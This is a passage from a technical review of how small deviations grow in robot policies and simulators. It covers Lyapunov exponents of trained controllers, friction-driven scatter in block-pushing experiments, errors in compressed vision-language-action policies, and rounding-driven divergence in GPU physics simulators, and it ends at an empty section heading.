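The tests of stability also used very small deviations. One shifted a humanoid's starting state by 0.0001, and the fine-tuned policy kept the runs close together while the original did not. A shove or a missed foothold would cause a far larger deviation. Young and Pugeault warn that the policy may converge poorly if it starts far from the conditions of the reference trajectory. The reference may also lie in a region where the robot has too little control to correct its errors, and the method may work less well if the policy can't observe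 the whole state.

### Low exponents in useless behaviour

PPO's exponents on the humanoid tasks were about 0.01 even before fine-tuning, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for SAC. But the PPO policies had not learned the tasks. Their average returns were 84 for standing, 28 for walking and 12 for running. A humanoid with such low returns probably spends most of the episode on the floor, where friction and contact damp its motion. GIFT then fine-tuned these policies to follow the best of a set of failed episodes, and their average returns fell to 13, 4 and 8.

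Rewarding only a low exponent can produce failures of this kind. In *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, Andrejev (2026) used an estimate of λ over the last 0.25 seconds as the reward for a pendulum that the policy can stabilise only by moving its pivot up and down. With this reward alone, the best policy would be to accelerate the pivot downwards forever, faster than gravity, so that the pendulum would fall upwards relative to the pivot and hang stably above it. Andrejev therefore added a large penalty for moving more than 10 centimetres from the centre.

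With the penalty, the policy caught a falling pendulum at 15 degrees from vertical and brought it back to within about a quarter of a degree, where it swung by only 0.01 degrees. Andrejev also trained the same algorithm with the squared angle in place of the exponent. That policy also kept the pendulum upright, but it moved irregularly over a much wider range.

One likely reason is that a squared angle gives almost no reward for removing a small error. In Andrejev's set-up, an error of 1 degree lowers the reward by less than 0.01 per step. The exponent measures how fast deviations grow or shrink, whatever their size, so it still distinguishes a policy that damps tiny errors from one that does not. GIFT's reward has the same weakness, since a distance of 0.01 from the target lowers it by only about 0.0006. However, Andrejev tested a single pendulum without contact, and a humanoid's exponent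 would be harder to estimate in such a short window.

### Changing the robot's body

The exponents also depend on the robot's body, so one can try to design a body that is easier to control. *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (Fadini and Coros, 2024) adjusts the body and the controller together. The simulator computes how the result changes with each length, mass or controller setting, so an optimiser can improve all of them at once.

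The first example is a two-link arm that has to reach a point 0.99 metres away. Optimisation changed the link lengths from 1 metre each to 0.9 and 0.1 metres, and made the controller's damping four to six times as strong. From 100 random starting states, the new arm settled faster and more regularly. But its full reach is now only 1 metre, so it has lost most of its ability to reach other targets.

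Fadini and Coros optimised a sinusoidal crawling gait for a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Their measure of stability improved from −0.56 to −0.61, and they take the negative values as evidence that trajectories are stable around the gait. This doesn't follow, because the measure is the sum of all the exponents. A robot with exponents of 0.20 and −0.81 would also have a sum of −0.61, but the positive exponent would still make its runs separate.

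The sum of the Lyapunov exponents measures how fast a volume of states shrinks, and damping shrinks it almost automatically. In another example, Fadini and Coros dropped a spider-like robot from a height of 1 metre and found that stronger damping and softer joints improved the score. Such joints may well absorb a fall better, but the score would also reward damping in a joint that has nothing to do with staying upright. Their calculation also averages the stretching at each step separately, without following how the stretched directions turn between steps, so it gives the correct sum but can overstate the largest exponent.

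### Proving that a policy returns to its target

A lower Lyapunov exponent makes small deviations grow more slowly, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will recover from any particular disturbance. Control engineers usually prove recovery with a Lyapunov function, a different concept named after the same mathematician. This function, V, depends on the system's state and is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V decreases at every step from every state in a region except the target, the system approaches the target from any starting point in the region, provided it stays inside the region.

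Such functions are hard to find for a trained policy. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing away from the target to gather speed before it can swing up. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore allow V to rise for a while, as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is lower than the current value:

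(1/M) · Σ σ(i) · V(s(t+i)) < V(s(t)),

where i runs from 1 to M and the weights σ(i) are non-negative and average at least 1. They build V from the policy's own estimate of future rewards and a second network that corrects it.

For trained policies that swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, the condition held at every sampled state, 10,000 for the pendulum and a million for the cart. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the condition could fail between the samples. Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs for a pendulum, a path-following task and a flying robot by training the controller and V together. The flying robot moves in a vertical plane, and its state has six numbers. They have not yet applied the method to humanoids or dexterous hands. A walking robot would also need a different target, because its gait is a repeating motion, not a single state.

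Even where the condition holds, the motion near the target may be irregular. Trained policies often settle close to the target without reaching it exactly, so Long and colleagues exclude a small ball of states around it when they check the condition. A policy that brings a pole upright and then keeps it moving chaotically inside that ball could satisfy the condition and still have a positive λ.

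## Manipulation tasks whose outcomes split

Robots that handle objects also get different outcomes from runs that seem to start alike. A grasp holds in one run and slips in the next, or a plug slides in once and jams the next time. When researchers looked closely at a robot pushing a block across a table, they found that much of the variation came from a starting condition that earlier models had ignored, rather than from chaos.

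### Two thousand identical pushes

In 2016, Yu and co-workers at MIT published a large set of recordings of a robot arm pushing steel objects. In one experiment, the arm used a thin vertical rod to push a block 150 mm at 20 mm per second, always at a right angle to the same edge. After each push, the arm hooked the rod into an off-centre ring on the block and dragged the block back to the middle of the table. It made 2,000 pushes on each of four surfaces: plywood and the plastics ABS, Delrin and polyurethane.

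Every push was the same relative to the block, but the 2,000 paths spread apart, and on some surfaces the end poses formed separate clusters. If friction were equal everywhere and in all directions, as most models assume, all the paths would have coincided.

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced much of this scatter to the drag back, which returned the block to roughly the same place but not to the same angle on the table. When they plotted the block's rotation during each push against its starting angle, most points lay close to a single curve. Friction on these surfaces depends on the direction of sliding, for example along or across the wood's fibres. For steel on plywood, their fitted coefficients range from about 0.22 to 0.29 depending on direction.

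The table compares the scatter in the pushes' outcomes, ignoring the starting angle, with the error that remains after predicting each outcome from that angle. The position figures are for the axis along which the block moved further.

| Surface | Rotation, angle ignored | Rotation, angle used | Position, angle ignored | Position, angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.74° | 2.07° | 8.57 mm | 3.39 mm |
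| ABS | 3.21° | 2.99° | 5.31 mm | 3.21 mm |
| Delrin | 1.28° | 1.28° | 3.21 mm | 1.61 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.53° | 1.14° | 11.39 mm | 1.56 mm |

On polyurethane, the starting angle accounts for about 94 per cent of the variance in rotation and 98 per cent of the variance in position. On plywood the shares are about 81 and 84 per cent. On ABS and Delrin, knowing the angle hardly improves the prediction of rotation. The block nearly always started at about the same angle on Delrin, so the angle could explain little of the variation there. Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining scatter to uneven surfaces and to wear, since hundreds of pushes ran along the same tracks.

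The clusters have a similar origin. Each push and drag turned the block, so one starting angle determined the next. On plywood, the block settled at one angle for many pushes, turned through a full circle and settled at the same angle again. On ABS, it stayed near one angle for about 150 pushes, then moved to another and remained there. Because many pushes started from a few favoured angles, the outcomes formed a few clusters. In a simulation of the plywood experiment with direction-dependent friction, the block reached the same stable angle within 50 cycles from all six starting angles tested. The loop that produced the scattered plot was therefore converging rather than chaotic.

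Someone who had recorded only the block's motion relative to its starting pose would have seen identical starts and different ends, and might have put the difference down to extreme sensitivity or pure chance. A model that draws the friction coefficient at random produces a similar spread of paths, so the spread alone can't identify the cause. Plotting the outcome against a suspected hidden variable can, because the points fall along a curve if that variable is responsible.

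Some pushes seem more sensitive than others, though. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) used the same set-up for pushes of only 1 cm, with 11 contact points and 31 angles, and repeated each push 100 times. Some pushes always gave nearly the same result, some gave a wide spread, and others gave several clusters. The standard deviation was between 10 and 40 per cent of the average motion. The same kinds of push were variable on every surface, so the contact point and angle evidently matter. But Bauza and Rodriguez did not shift the start by known amounts, so one can't calculate how fast the initial differences grew.

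### Small action errors in compressed policies

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns the robot's next few motions. These models have billions of weights, and engineers often compress them through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The compressed policy's actions differ slightly from the original's, so comparing the two policies is a way to study the effects of small action errors.

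In *DyQ-VLA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) also added errors deliberately. They ran a policy in simulation, then repeated the run from the same initial state with the same random numbers, but with an offset added to one action. When they added the same offset at two different steps, the robot recovered in one run and failed in the other. When they kept the step and the size of the offset fixed, the outcome depended on the offset's direction.

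The runs shared their starting state and random numbers, so only gradual growth of the offset or a change of contact can explain the split. Zheng and colleagues show these runs as individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often an offset of that size changes the outcome.

The averages suggest that small action differences don't often change the outcome. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the model π0.5 succeeded in 97.0 per cent of episodes at its normal 16-bit precision. In the successful episodes, the robot's hand was on average 60 mm from the path in a human demonstration. With 4-bit weights and 4-bit internal signals, the distance rose to 91 mm, but success fell only to 94.1 per cent. The compressed policy took about 7 per cent more steps, presumably because it made more corrections. These distances leave out the failed episodes, in which the hand may well have strayed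 further.

The timing of errors also matters. Zheng and colleagues built a method that uses higher precision at the steps where it predicts errors will do more harm. When they shuffled the order of the precision levels, the average distance from the demonstration rose from 55 to 66 mm, and the success rate fell from 97.8 to 96.7 per cent.

### Errors that demonstrations don't reveal

A compressed policy can match the original on recorded demonstrations and still fail when it controls the robot. *Quantizing in the Loop* (Chen, Chamadol and colleagues, November 2026) explains this with a sum of two terms, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose compression changes w₂ by 0.3. If x₂ is about 0.01 throughout the demonstrations, the output is wrong by only 0.003, and a compression method that tests its result on those demonstrations will accept the error. If a slightly different action then takes the robot to a state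 where x₂ is 0.5, the output is wrong by 0.15. The next action differs more, and the robot may move further from anything in the demonstrations.

In one of their examples, both policies start from the same state with the same random noise and are told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The original model, GR00T N1.7, opens it after choosing actions 19 times. The 2-bit version reaches for the upper drawer and stalls, and the middle drawer is still closed after 38 choices. The failure may have grown from a small deviation, but compression may also have changed how the policy interprets the scene.

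To find the hidden errors, Chen and colleagues ran the compressed policy 256 times. They then compressed the original again, this time checking the errors on states from those runs and on altered images as well as on the demonstrations. Their full method, LoopQ, then adjusts a small number of parameters to bring the compressed policy closer to the original. The table gives success rates for π0.5. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose.

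| Version of π0.5 | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| 2 bits, demonstrations only (QTIP) | 97.6% | 72.6% |
| 2 bits, closed-loop states added | 98.1% | 73.4% |
| 2 bits, LoopQ | 97.6% | 74.9% |
| 1 bit, demonstrations only (QTIP) | 65.6% | 39.9% |
| 1 bit, closed-loop states added | 73.9% | 45.0% |
| 1 bit, LoopQ | 80.0% | 49.8% |

At 2 bits, the best compression methods reduce performance only when the scene changes, not on the ordinary tasks. At 1 bit, the policy compressed using only demonstrations still completes 92 per cent of the tasks that vary only the objects, but just 28 per cent of the long ones. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but so would a constant chance of failure at each stage, because long tasks have more stages.

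The evidence for the closed-loop explanation is mixed. When Chen and colleagues added the robot's own states and images with altered lighting and cropping, the compression error on states the policy visits fell in 427 of GR00T's 432 layers. GR00T's success on LIBERO-Plus also rose, from 55.9 to 57.5 per cent, but adding only the robot's own states lowered it to 54.8 per cent. On a real arm, the 2-bit LoopQ policy succeeded in 58 of 75 trials and the original in 59, so the remaining errors made little difference to those three tasks.

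Compression also differs from a single offset because it changes the action at every step. A persistent error can pull the robot off course even if the control loop shrinks each deviation, so the compressed policy's failure isn't evidence of a positive Lyapunov exponent.

### Drift is not a growth rate

None of the pushing or compression experiments measures an exponential growth rate. Zheng and colleagues came closest by tracking the difference between matched runs over time. After offsets of equal size, the average difference grew at some steps, shrank at others and stayed about the same at the rest. Errors in the hand's rotation drifted steadily towards larger values, while errors in its position varied widely around a stable average. Zheng and colleagues did not fit a growth rate to these results, and small errors that simply added up would also produce a steady drift.

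Their measure of sensitivity divides the change in the policy's next actions by the size of the current error. This corresponds to the policy's slope, ∂π/∂s, in the Jacobian of the closed loop. It leaves out the physics, so it is not a growth rate, though it is easy to mistake for one. A high value may equally mean that the policy is overreacting to the error or correcting it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DA-PTQ*, describe compression errors as progressively amplified, but their formula for the total deviation of the hand only adds them:

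E = Σ J(t) · ε(t),

where ε(t) is the action error at step t and J(t) converts it into a displacement of the hand. The arm's geometry can magnify each error once, but an error at one step has no effect on later errors. The two kinds of growth give very different predictions. If each step adds 0.1 mm in the same direction, the deviation reaches 10 mm after 100 steps. If an initial deviation of 0.1 mm grows by 17 per cent a step, it reaches 10 mm after about 29 steps without any further errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may miss the complex dynamics of contact-rich tasks.

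Repeating the matched runs with smaller and smaller offsets would help distinguish steady exponential growth from a sudden jump at contact.

### Repeating the same test on a real arm

Even repeating a test exactly is difficult on real hardware. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to control the SO-101, a low-cost arm. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green felt ball into a basket while ignoring two red ones. Each test used the same ten arrangements of the balls.

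In twelve cases, Cowling tested the same trained network twice on all ten arrangements. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 repeats. About 44 would be expected to change if every episode were an independent draw at the average success rate of its pair of tests. The number of successes out of ten differed by 2.0 on average between the two tests, and one network scored 7 in its first test and 2 six days later. The arrangement had some influence, as the second attempt at the same arrangement succeeded in 39 of 56 cases after a success and in 23 of 44 after a failure.

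These figures show how unreliable a single trial is, but not why. An operator put the balls back by hand within 20 seconds, so their positions probably differed slightly. The light also varied, and the felt wore down. The two kinds of policy that Cowling re-tested, π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, also generate their actions from fresh random noise, so the actions differ even if the camera images are identical.

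In *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied policies that plan a short sequence of motions from a matching sequence of random numbers, called the initial noise. These numbers average zero in the long run, but their average over one short sequence is usually slightly above or below zero. Lee and colleagues found that this average pushes the whole motion in one direction, and that the same noise has a similar effect in different scenes. In one example, the push makes a cube fall while the robot is stacking it.

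They reduced the effect by subtracting the average from the noise and by training the policy to give similar actions for opposite noise samples. On a real robot, π0.5's average success rate rose from 40 to 68 per cent. The gains were smaller in simulation. With GR00T N1.7 controlling a simulated Google robot, the mean squared variation in its actions fell by 73 per cent, but success rose by only 2.7 points in one version of the test and 5.7 in the other. Most of the variation they removed had evidently not affected the outcome. The extra training may also have improved the policy in ways unrelated to noise, since subtracting the average alone raised success by only about half a point in both versions.

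Policy randomness and physical sensitivity therefore have to be measured separately. The policy's noise causes a deviation, and the physics and later corrections determine whether it changes the outcome. One could run each arrangement several times with the same noise, then several times with fresh noise. Apart from rounding and timing differences in the computer, any variation in the first set comes from the physical set-up, and any additional variation in the second comes from the policy.

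Holding the noise fixed is easy for many of these policies. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) points out that with DDIM, a common deterministic method of generating actions, the initial noise is the only random element. In that work, a robot took a variety of routes past the same obstacles when run with 300 different fixed noise samples.

### Grasping, insertion and release

Cowling's recordings also show where in the task the robot fails. In the four training set-ups that worked reasonably well, the arm started moving in 741 episodes. The gripper closed around the ball in 540 of these, held on to it in 405 and delivered it in 385. About a quarter of the grasps failed after the gripper closed around the ball, but once the grasp was secure, the robot lost only 5 per cent of the balls before reaching the basket.

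A stage can have a high failure rate without being sensitive, because a badly trained policy may miss the ball by several centimetres every time. A better test is to move the object by a known amount just before the grasp, as *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) does. Without a shift, the grasp succeeded in 89.3 per cent of trials. With random shifts of up to 10 mm and rotations of up to 5 degrees, the rate fell gradually to 80.4 per cent, so closing the fingers absorbed most errors of this size. Each grasp could still have a sharp boundary between success and failure, because averaging over many objects and shifts would smooth it out.

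The effect of a poor grasp may also appear later. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), in which a drone picks up and carries objects, compares grasps by different policies, each followed by the same carrying policy. After apparently successful grasps by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, carrying failed in 16.7 per cent of episodes in one task and 30.3 per cent in another. In both tasks, the drone lost its grip in 14.1 per cent of episodes. The grasp had already made failure more likely, but someone who looked only at the moment of failure would blame the flight.

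*PhaForce* (2026) describes connector insertion as highly sensitive to small pose errors. If the connector hits the rim of the socket too hard, it can rotate inside the gripper, and the policy then has to correct a much larger error than the one that caused the collision.

*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) tests a policy that moves a parcel with a robotic hand and inserts it into a space. The policy succeeded in all 100 episodes at normal speed but in only 53 at double speed. Of the 47 failures, 45 were misalignments or jams during insertion, and only one happened because the parcel slipped too far in the hand. In 89 of the double-speed episodes, the parcel went in far enough to count as inserted, but 36 of these still failed the final check after the hand had let go and the parcel had settled. Once the hand lets go, it can no longer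 correct the parcel's position.

Small errors matter less in free motion because the outcome margin is usually wider. If a hand is 2 cm off course while it carries a cup through open space, the policy can detect the error in the next image and correct it before anything touches. At a socket with a millimetre of clearance, the same error causes a collision. The object may then have moved, tilted or fallen, in which case returning the hand to its original path is no longer enough to complete the task.

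Frequent feedback can also make insertion more tolerant of errors. Many policies plan a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a simulated robot has to insert a table leg into a socket and screw it in. The paper reports that when the robot carried out many actions between observations, most failures came from missing the socket or from the table top sliding away during screwing. Both became rare when observations were more frequent, because the policy could aim again or respond as soon as the table top began to slide.

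But more corrections don't always help. *PACE* (2026) describes a failed attempt to insert a USB plug in which the gripper kept moving towards the right position without first lifting the plug clear of the socket. The tip stayed in contact and acted as a pivot, so each sideways correction tilted the plug a little more until it jammed. *PACE* proposes training the policy on more demonstrations of recovery from collisions.

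## How rounding errors change simulated episodes

Matched runs, like those in which Zheng and colleagues changed a single action, are informative only if the simulator reproduces the same episode when nothing is changed. Many simulators don't, particularly those that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Two runs of the same episode first differ in the last digit of some number, and the closed loop may enlarge that difference until it changes the outcome.

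### Where the first difference comes from

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads. If each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run. Matrix multiplication usually avoids this variation on a single GPU. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that another model of GPU may split the same sum differently, and that its circuits may round intermediate results in another way.

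Programmers can prevent the order of additions from changing the total. The particle simulator in *On the Numerical Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation* (2026) stores its totals as whole multiples of a tiny unit. Whole numbers add exactly, so every order gives the same total. In a test of this method, the largest error was 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ in the best of eight runs with ordinary GPU additions.

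Several other things can change the last digits even if the code, seed and starting state look the same:

- Most GPU simulators use single precision, which keeps about seven digits. Some GPUs can also multiply matrices in a faster format, TF32, which keeps about three. Google DeepMind warns of reproducibility problems with MuJoCo Playground, its collection of simulated robot tasks, on NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series, under a heading about GPU precision.
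- Numbers far from zero have coarser spacing. Just above 1 metre, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.12 micrometres apart, but at 126 metres they are 7.6 micrometres apart. A robot at the edge of a grid of 4,096 copies, spaced 4 metres apart, is about that far from the centre. MuJoCo reduces the problem by storing many quantities relative to each robot's own centre of mass.
- Contact solvers often start from the accelerations of the previous step, which is called a warm start. If someone saves a state in mid-episode and reloads it without those accelerations, the next step may come out slightly different.
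- A new software version may reorder a calculation. The documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, gives this as the reason why MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes between versions. In one case that MuJoCo's list of changes records, the developers moved the point at which the program updates its warm-start values, and this altered the output of one integration method.

### One difference in a contact solver

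Suppose a box rests on two corners, and the solver has to find the upward forces f₁ and f₂ that satisfy

2f₁ + f₂ = 3,

f₁ + 2f₂ = 3.

Each force appears in both equations because a push at one corner also affects the motion of the other corner. The solution is f₁ = f₂ = 1. MuJoCo offers several methods for finding it. One of them, projected Gauss–Seidel, adjusts one force at a time while holding the other fixed, and sets any negative force to zero.

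If the solver starts from zero and takes the left corner first, one sweep gives f₁ = 1.5 and f₂ = 0.75. If it takes the right corner first, the two values swap, so the box begins to tip in the opposite direction. Each further sweep divides the error by four. After ten sweeps, the two orders' values of f₁ still differ by about 3 millionths.

The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation states that ten sweeps typically give a solution practically indistinguishable from the exact one. Nobody watching the box would notice a difference of 3 millionths, but it is more than ten billion times the rounding error in double precision.

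A rounding error can therefore turn into a much larger difference within a single time step:

1. Two runs disagree in the last digit of a corner's height.
2. The simulator lists every pair of bodies closer than some threshold as a contact. If the corner is almost exactly at the threshold, only one run lists it. The two runs may also list their contacts in different orders.
3. The solver sweeps through its list and stops when the forces hardly change any more. One run may stop a sweep earlier than the other.
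4. The forces determine the new positions and velocities, from which the simulator makes its next list of contacts.

At most steps no corner is so close to a threshold, and the solver passes the difference on without such a jump.

### How many steps it takes

If a relative error ε grows smoothly at rate λ, it reaches order 1 after ln(1/ε)/λ steps, which is the prediction horizon. The table uses two rates that Young and Pugeault found, 0.16 for Dreamer V3 on the walker and 0.0034 for the SAC humanoid after fine-tuning with GIFT.

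| Number format | Relative rounding error | Steps at λ = 0.16 | Steps at λ = 0.0034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 230 | 10,800 |
| Single precision | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 104 | 4,900 |
| TF32 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 48 | 2,200 |

An episode of the walker lasts 1,000 steps, and at λ = 0.16 two runs visibly diverge in fewer than 250, even in double precision. At the lower rate, no format gives a visible difference before the episode ends.

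New rounding errors arise at every step, but they change these figures little because the earliest error has the most time to grow. Even if every error pointed in the same direction, the runs would separate only about 12 steps sooner at λ = 0.16. In a stable loop with λ = −0.16, the accumulated error would never exceed about seven times a single rounding error.

A jump in the contact solver matters more. If it increases the error from 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, the runs separate after only about 80 more steps.

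### What the simulators' makers say

According to *Simulation*, from the MuJoCo 3.11.0 guide, the simulator is deterministic. Continuing from a saved state gives identical results if the state is complete, including the warm-start values. When the solver converges fully, a different warm start has no perceptible effect on the next step, but small differences may then grow exponentially. The effect is significant immediately if the user limits the solver's iterations, as people sometimes do in MJX, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs.

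According to the reproducibility notes in MuJoCo's documentation, exact repetition is guaranteed only within one version. The documentation warns that any numerical difference, however small, will become significant, especially in systems with contact, because contact events have high Lyapunov exponents both in rigid-body simulators and in the real world.

The warning is sound practical advice, but the notes contain no measurements, and the claim is too general. A Lyapunov exponent is an average over a long run, so a single contact doesn't have one. Some contacts also remove differences, as when Bhatt and colleagues' soft hand squeezed a cube into place.

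Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* (version 3.0 beta documentation) guarantees identical results for rigid and jointed bodies on the same hardware and software version, but results may vary on other hardware. Changing physical properties such as friction during a run may also change the order in which the GPU carries out operations, so the page recommends setting them before the simulation starts. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports the same limitation for Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, and accepts it as a tradeoff for running many simulations in parallel.

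Isaac Lab's guarantee excludes cloth and soft bodies. *PhysLDM* (2026) simulates dropping a soft tennis racket five times, using the same GPU and byte-identical inputs. It traces divergence between runs to two causes. The order of additions changes from run to run, which introduces a rounding difference that would be harmless on its own, and the soft body's chaotic dynamics can then enlarge that difference.

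The *Setup* guide for ManiSkill, another robot simulator, warns that an error of only 0.001 can lead to different results in precise tasks such as PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. It recommends testing a policy on the same type of simulation, CPU or GPU, that produced its training demonstrations. An error of 0.001 is more than 10,000 times a single-precision rounding error, so the warning also applies to lasting differences between two physics programs.

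### Twenty-seven cubes in seven simulators

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (July 2026) compared the repeatability of seven GPU simulators in *GPUSimBench*. In their test scene, a 178-gram steel ball rolls down a 20-degree slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide and weighing 5 grams. They ran 16 copies of the scene in parallel, repeated the whole run ten times, and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They fixed the seeds and added no deliberate randomness. They also performed the experiment 16 times with a real ball and cubes.

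The distance between two results is the average distance between paired cubes, where each cube in one result is paired with a cube in the other to make that average as small as possible. This measure ignores height and doesn't track which cube is which, so individual cubes may have moved further apart than the measured distance. The comparisons between runs and with the real trials pool all 16 copies.

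| Simulator | Between copies (cm) | Between runs (cm) | From real results (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 | 5.40 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.78 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.97 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 | 211.60 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.38 |

Zhang and colleagues sort the simulators into four regimes. In Genesis and MJX, any differences between copies or between runs were too small to appear in the table's rounded figures. In Madrona and MuJoCo Warp, the table shows differences both between copies and between runs.

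In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the copies ended more than two cube widths apart on average, yet each new run reproduced the same overall pattern. This suggests a fixed difference between the copies. Both simulators place their copies at different points in a shared world, so each copy's coordinates round differently, in the same way every time. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the spread to changes in the order of operations inside PhysX, the physics engine that both simulators use, but if the order changed at random, it would probably also vary from run to run. Giving every copy the same coordinates would test the rounding explanation.

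MuJoCo Playground had the opposite pattern. All 16 copies agreed within a run, but the next run gave a different result. Something must have changed once per run and affected every copy equally, perhaps the choice of GPU routines when the program started. Playground is built on MJX, whose own results did repeat, so the physics engine alone doesn't determine whether results repeat.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that tiny differences change the order of contacts, which contacts are active, or when the solver stops. They did not trace these events in the simulators, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

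The scene may also make the differences unusually large. The ball starts exactly on the centre line of the stack, and the cubes touch face to face. In an ideal calculation, many impacts would happen at the same instant, so rounding may decide their order and therefore the result. Zhang and colleagues used only this contact scene and one GPU, an RTX 5070, and warn that other hardware or software versions may give different results.

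Repeatability is a poor guide to accuracy. ManiSkill came closest to the real results even though its copies produced different outcomes, while Genesis produced the same outcome each time but was almost twice as far from the real results. Madrona's cubes slid more than 2 metres too far on average because its solver produced too little friction. A simulator whose 16 copies all produce the same outcome is also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because its single arrangement of cubes is compared with 16 different real ones.

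### From the physics to the policy

A policy can give rounding errors another way to grow. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced this growth in one episode of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They ran the same vision-language-action model with the same seed and starting state on two computers with the same type of GPU but different CPUs.

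The simulated states differed after the first step, but the camera images remained identical until step 54 and the actions until step 58. Physics alone therefore enlarged the difference until step 58. Much of the growth occurred around a bowl that the robot was grasping and lifting, and at one stage the contact between the bowl and the table differed between the runs. The actions probably changed four steps after the images because this policy plans several actions from each observation. At step 88, the reward and the signal that ends the episode differed too.

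The exact guarantee for discrete actions assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. That assumption failed across these two CPUs at the first step, before the policy had chosen a different action.

Not every difference spreads this far. When Jiang and colleagues changed the CPU for ten LIBERO tasks, the states differed in all ten, but the images and actions differed in only five. In CALVIN, another manipulation benchmark, changing the CPU produced no differences in any of 50 pairs of test sequences.

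Changing the type of GPU altered the policy's actions by step 10 in all four benchmarks tested, including CALVIN. The GPU runs the policy's neural network, so the first difference can arise in the network's output even if the physics is identical. Different actions don't always change the outcome; in one comparison, on the SimplerEnv benchmark, both runs failed.

Jiang and colleagues' recordings of repeated runs on the same machine matched bit for bit. They conclude that researchers should record hardware and software versions and publish the outcome of every episode, but shouldn't demand exact agreement between different computers. These comparisons cover too few episodes to show how often changing hardware turns success into failure.

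### Scores that change and scores that don't

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, tried to reproduce the scores of the policy that won a 2025 competition on simulated household chores. The competition used 50 tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, each with ten starting arrangements. The researchers used the published network and seeds and the official installation script, but their scores differed widely from the posted ones on most tasks. The gap exceeded 27 per cent for storing food, assembling gift baskets and sorting household items.

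They suggest that the simulator may draw light, shadows or objects slightly differently in each run, and that the policy is sensitive to these differences. They present this as one potential cause but did not isolate it. Different hardware or chance could also have contributed. If every trial ended in complete success or complete failure with equal probability, the difference between two averages of ten trials would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Gaps of 27 points would then be common among 50 tasks, even if the simulator had no faults.

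Average scores over many tasks can be much steadier. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on 42 simulated tasks, with three random seeds on each of three GPUs. The standard deviation of each policy's average success rate across the GPUs was at most 0.5 percentage points overall, and at most 1.1 points within separate groups of tasks, such as those that require precision or memory.

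This is good evidence that the averages are repeatable in that set-up, but it is a limited test of hardware differences. All three GPUs were RTX 4090s, and Chen and colleagues used only one layout of each task. The success rates were also very low, with 8.8 per cent for the best policy on the full benchmark, and averages near zero vary less by chance. Over 1,000 independent episodes, chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points at a success rate of 5 per cent, compared with 1.6 points at 50 per cent.

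The average success rate can stay nearly the same even when the outcomes of many episodes change. Suppose a policy succeeds in 450 of 500 episodes, and running it on a new computer changes 40 of the outcomes, or 8 per cent. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the number of successes typically shifts by about √40 ≈ 6 episodes, or 1.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss when comparing only the averages.

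Averaging over episodes cancels these changes only if they are independent and balanced. Sixteen identical copies in MJX that start from the same state all give the same outcome, so averaging them removes no noise. A coarser number format or a solver that stops too early may also push every episode in the same direction, and running more episodes doesn't remove that bias.

Small shifts in an average still matter when researchers compare policies. Jiang and colleagues examined claims of a new record on LIBERO and found that the published scores were enough to show a statistically significant improvement in only 19.8 per cent of cases. A gain of half a point could therefore come from the choice of computer or from chance.

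### Whether the sensitivity belongs to the task

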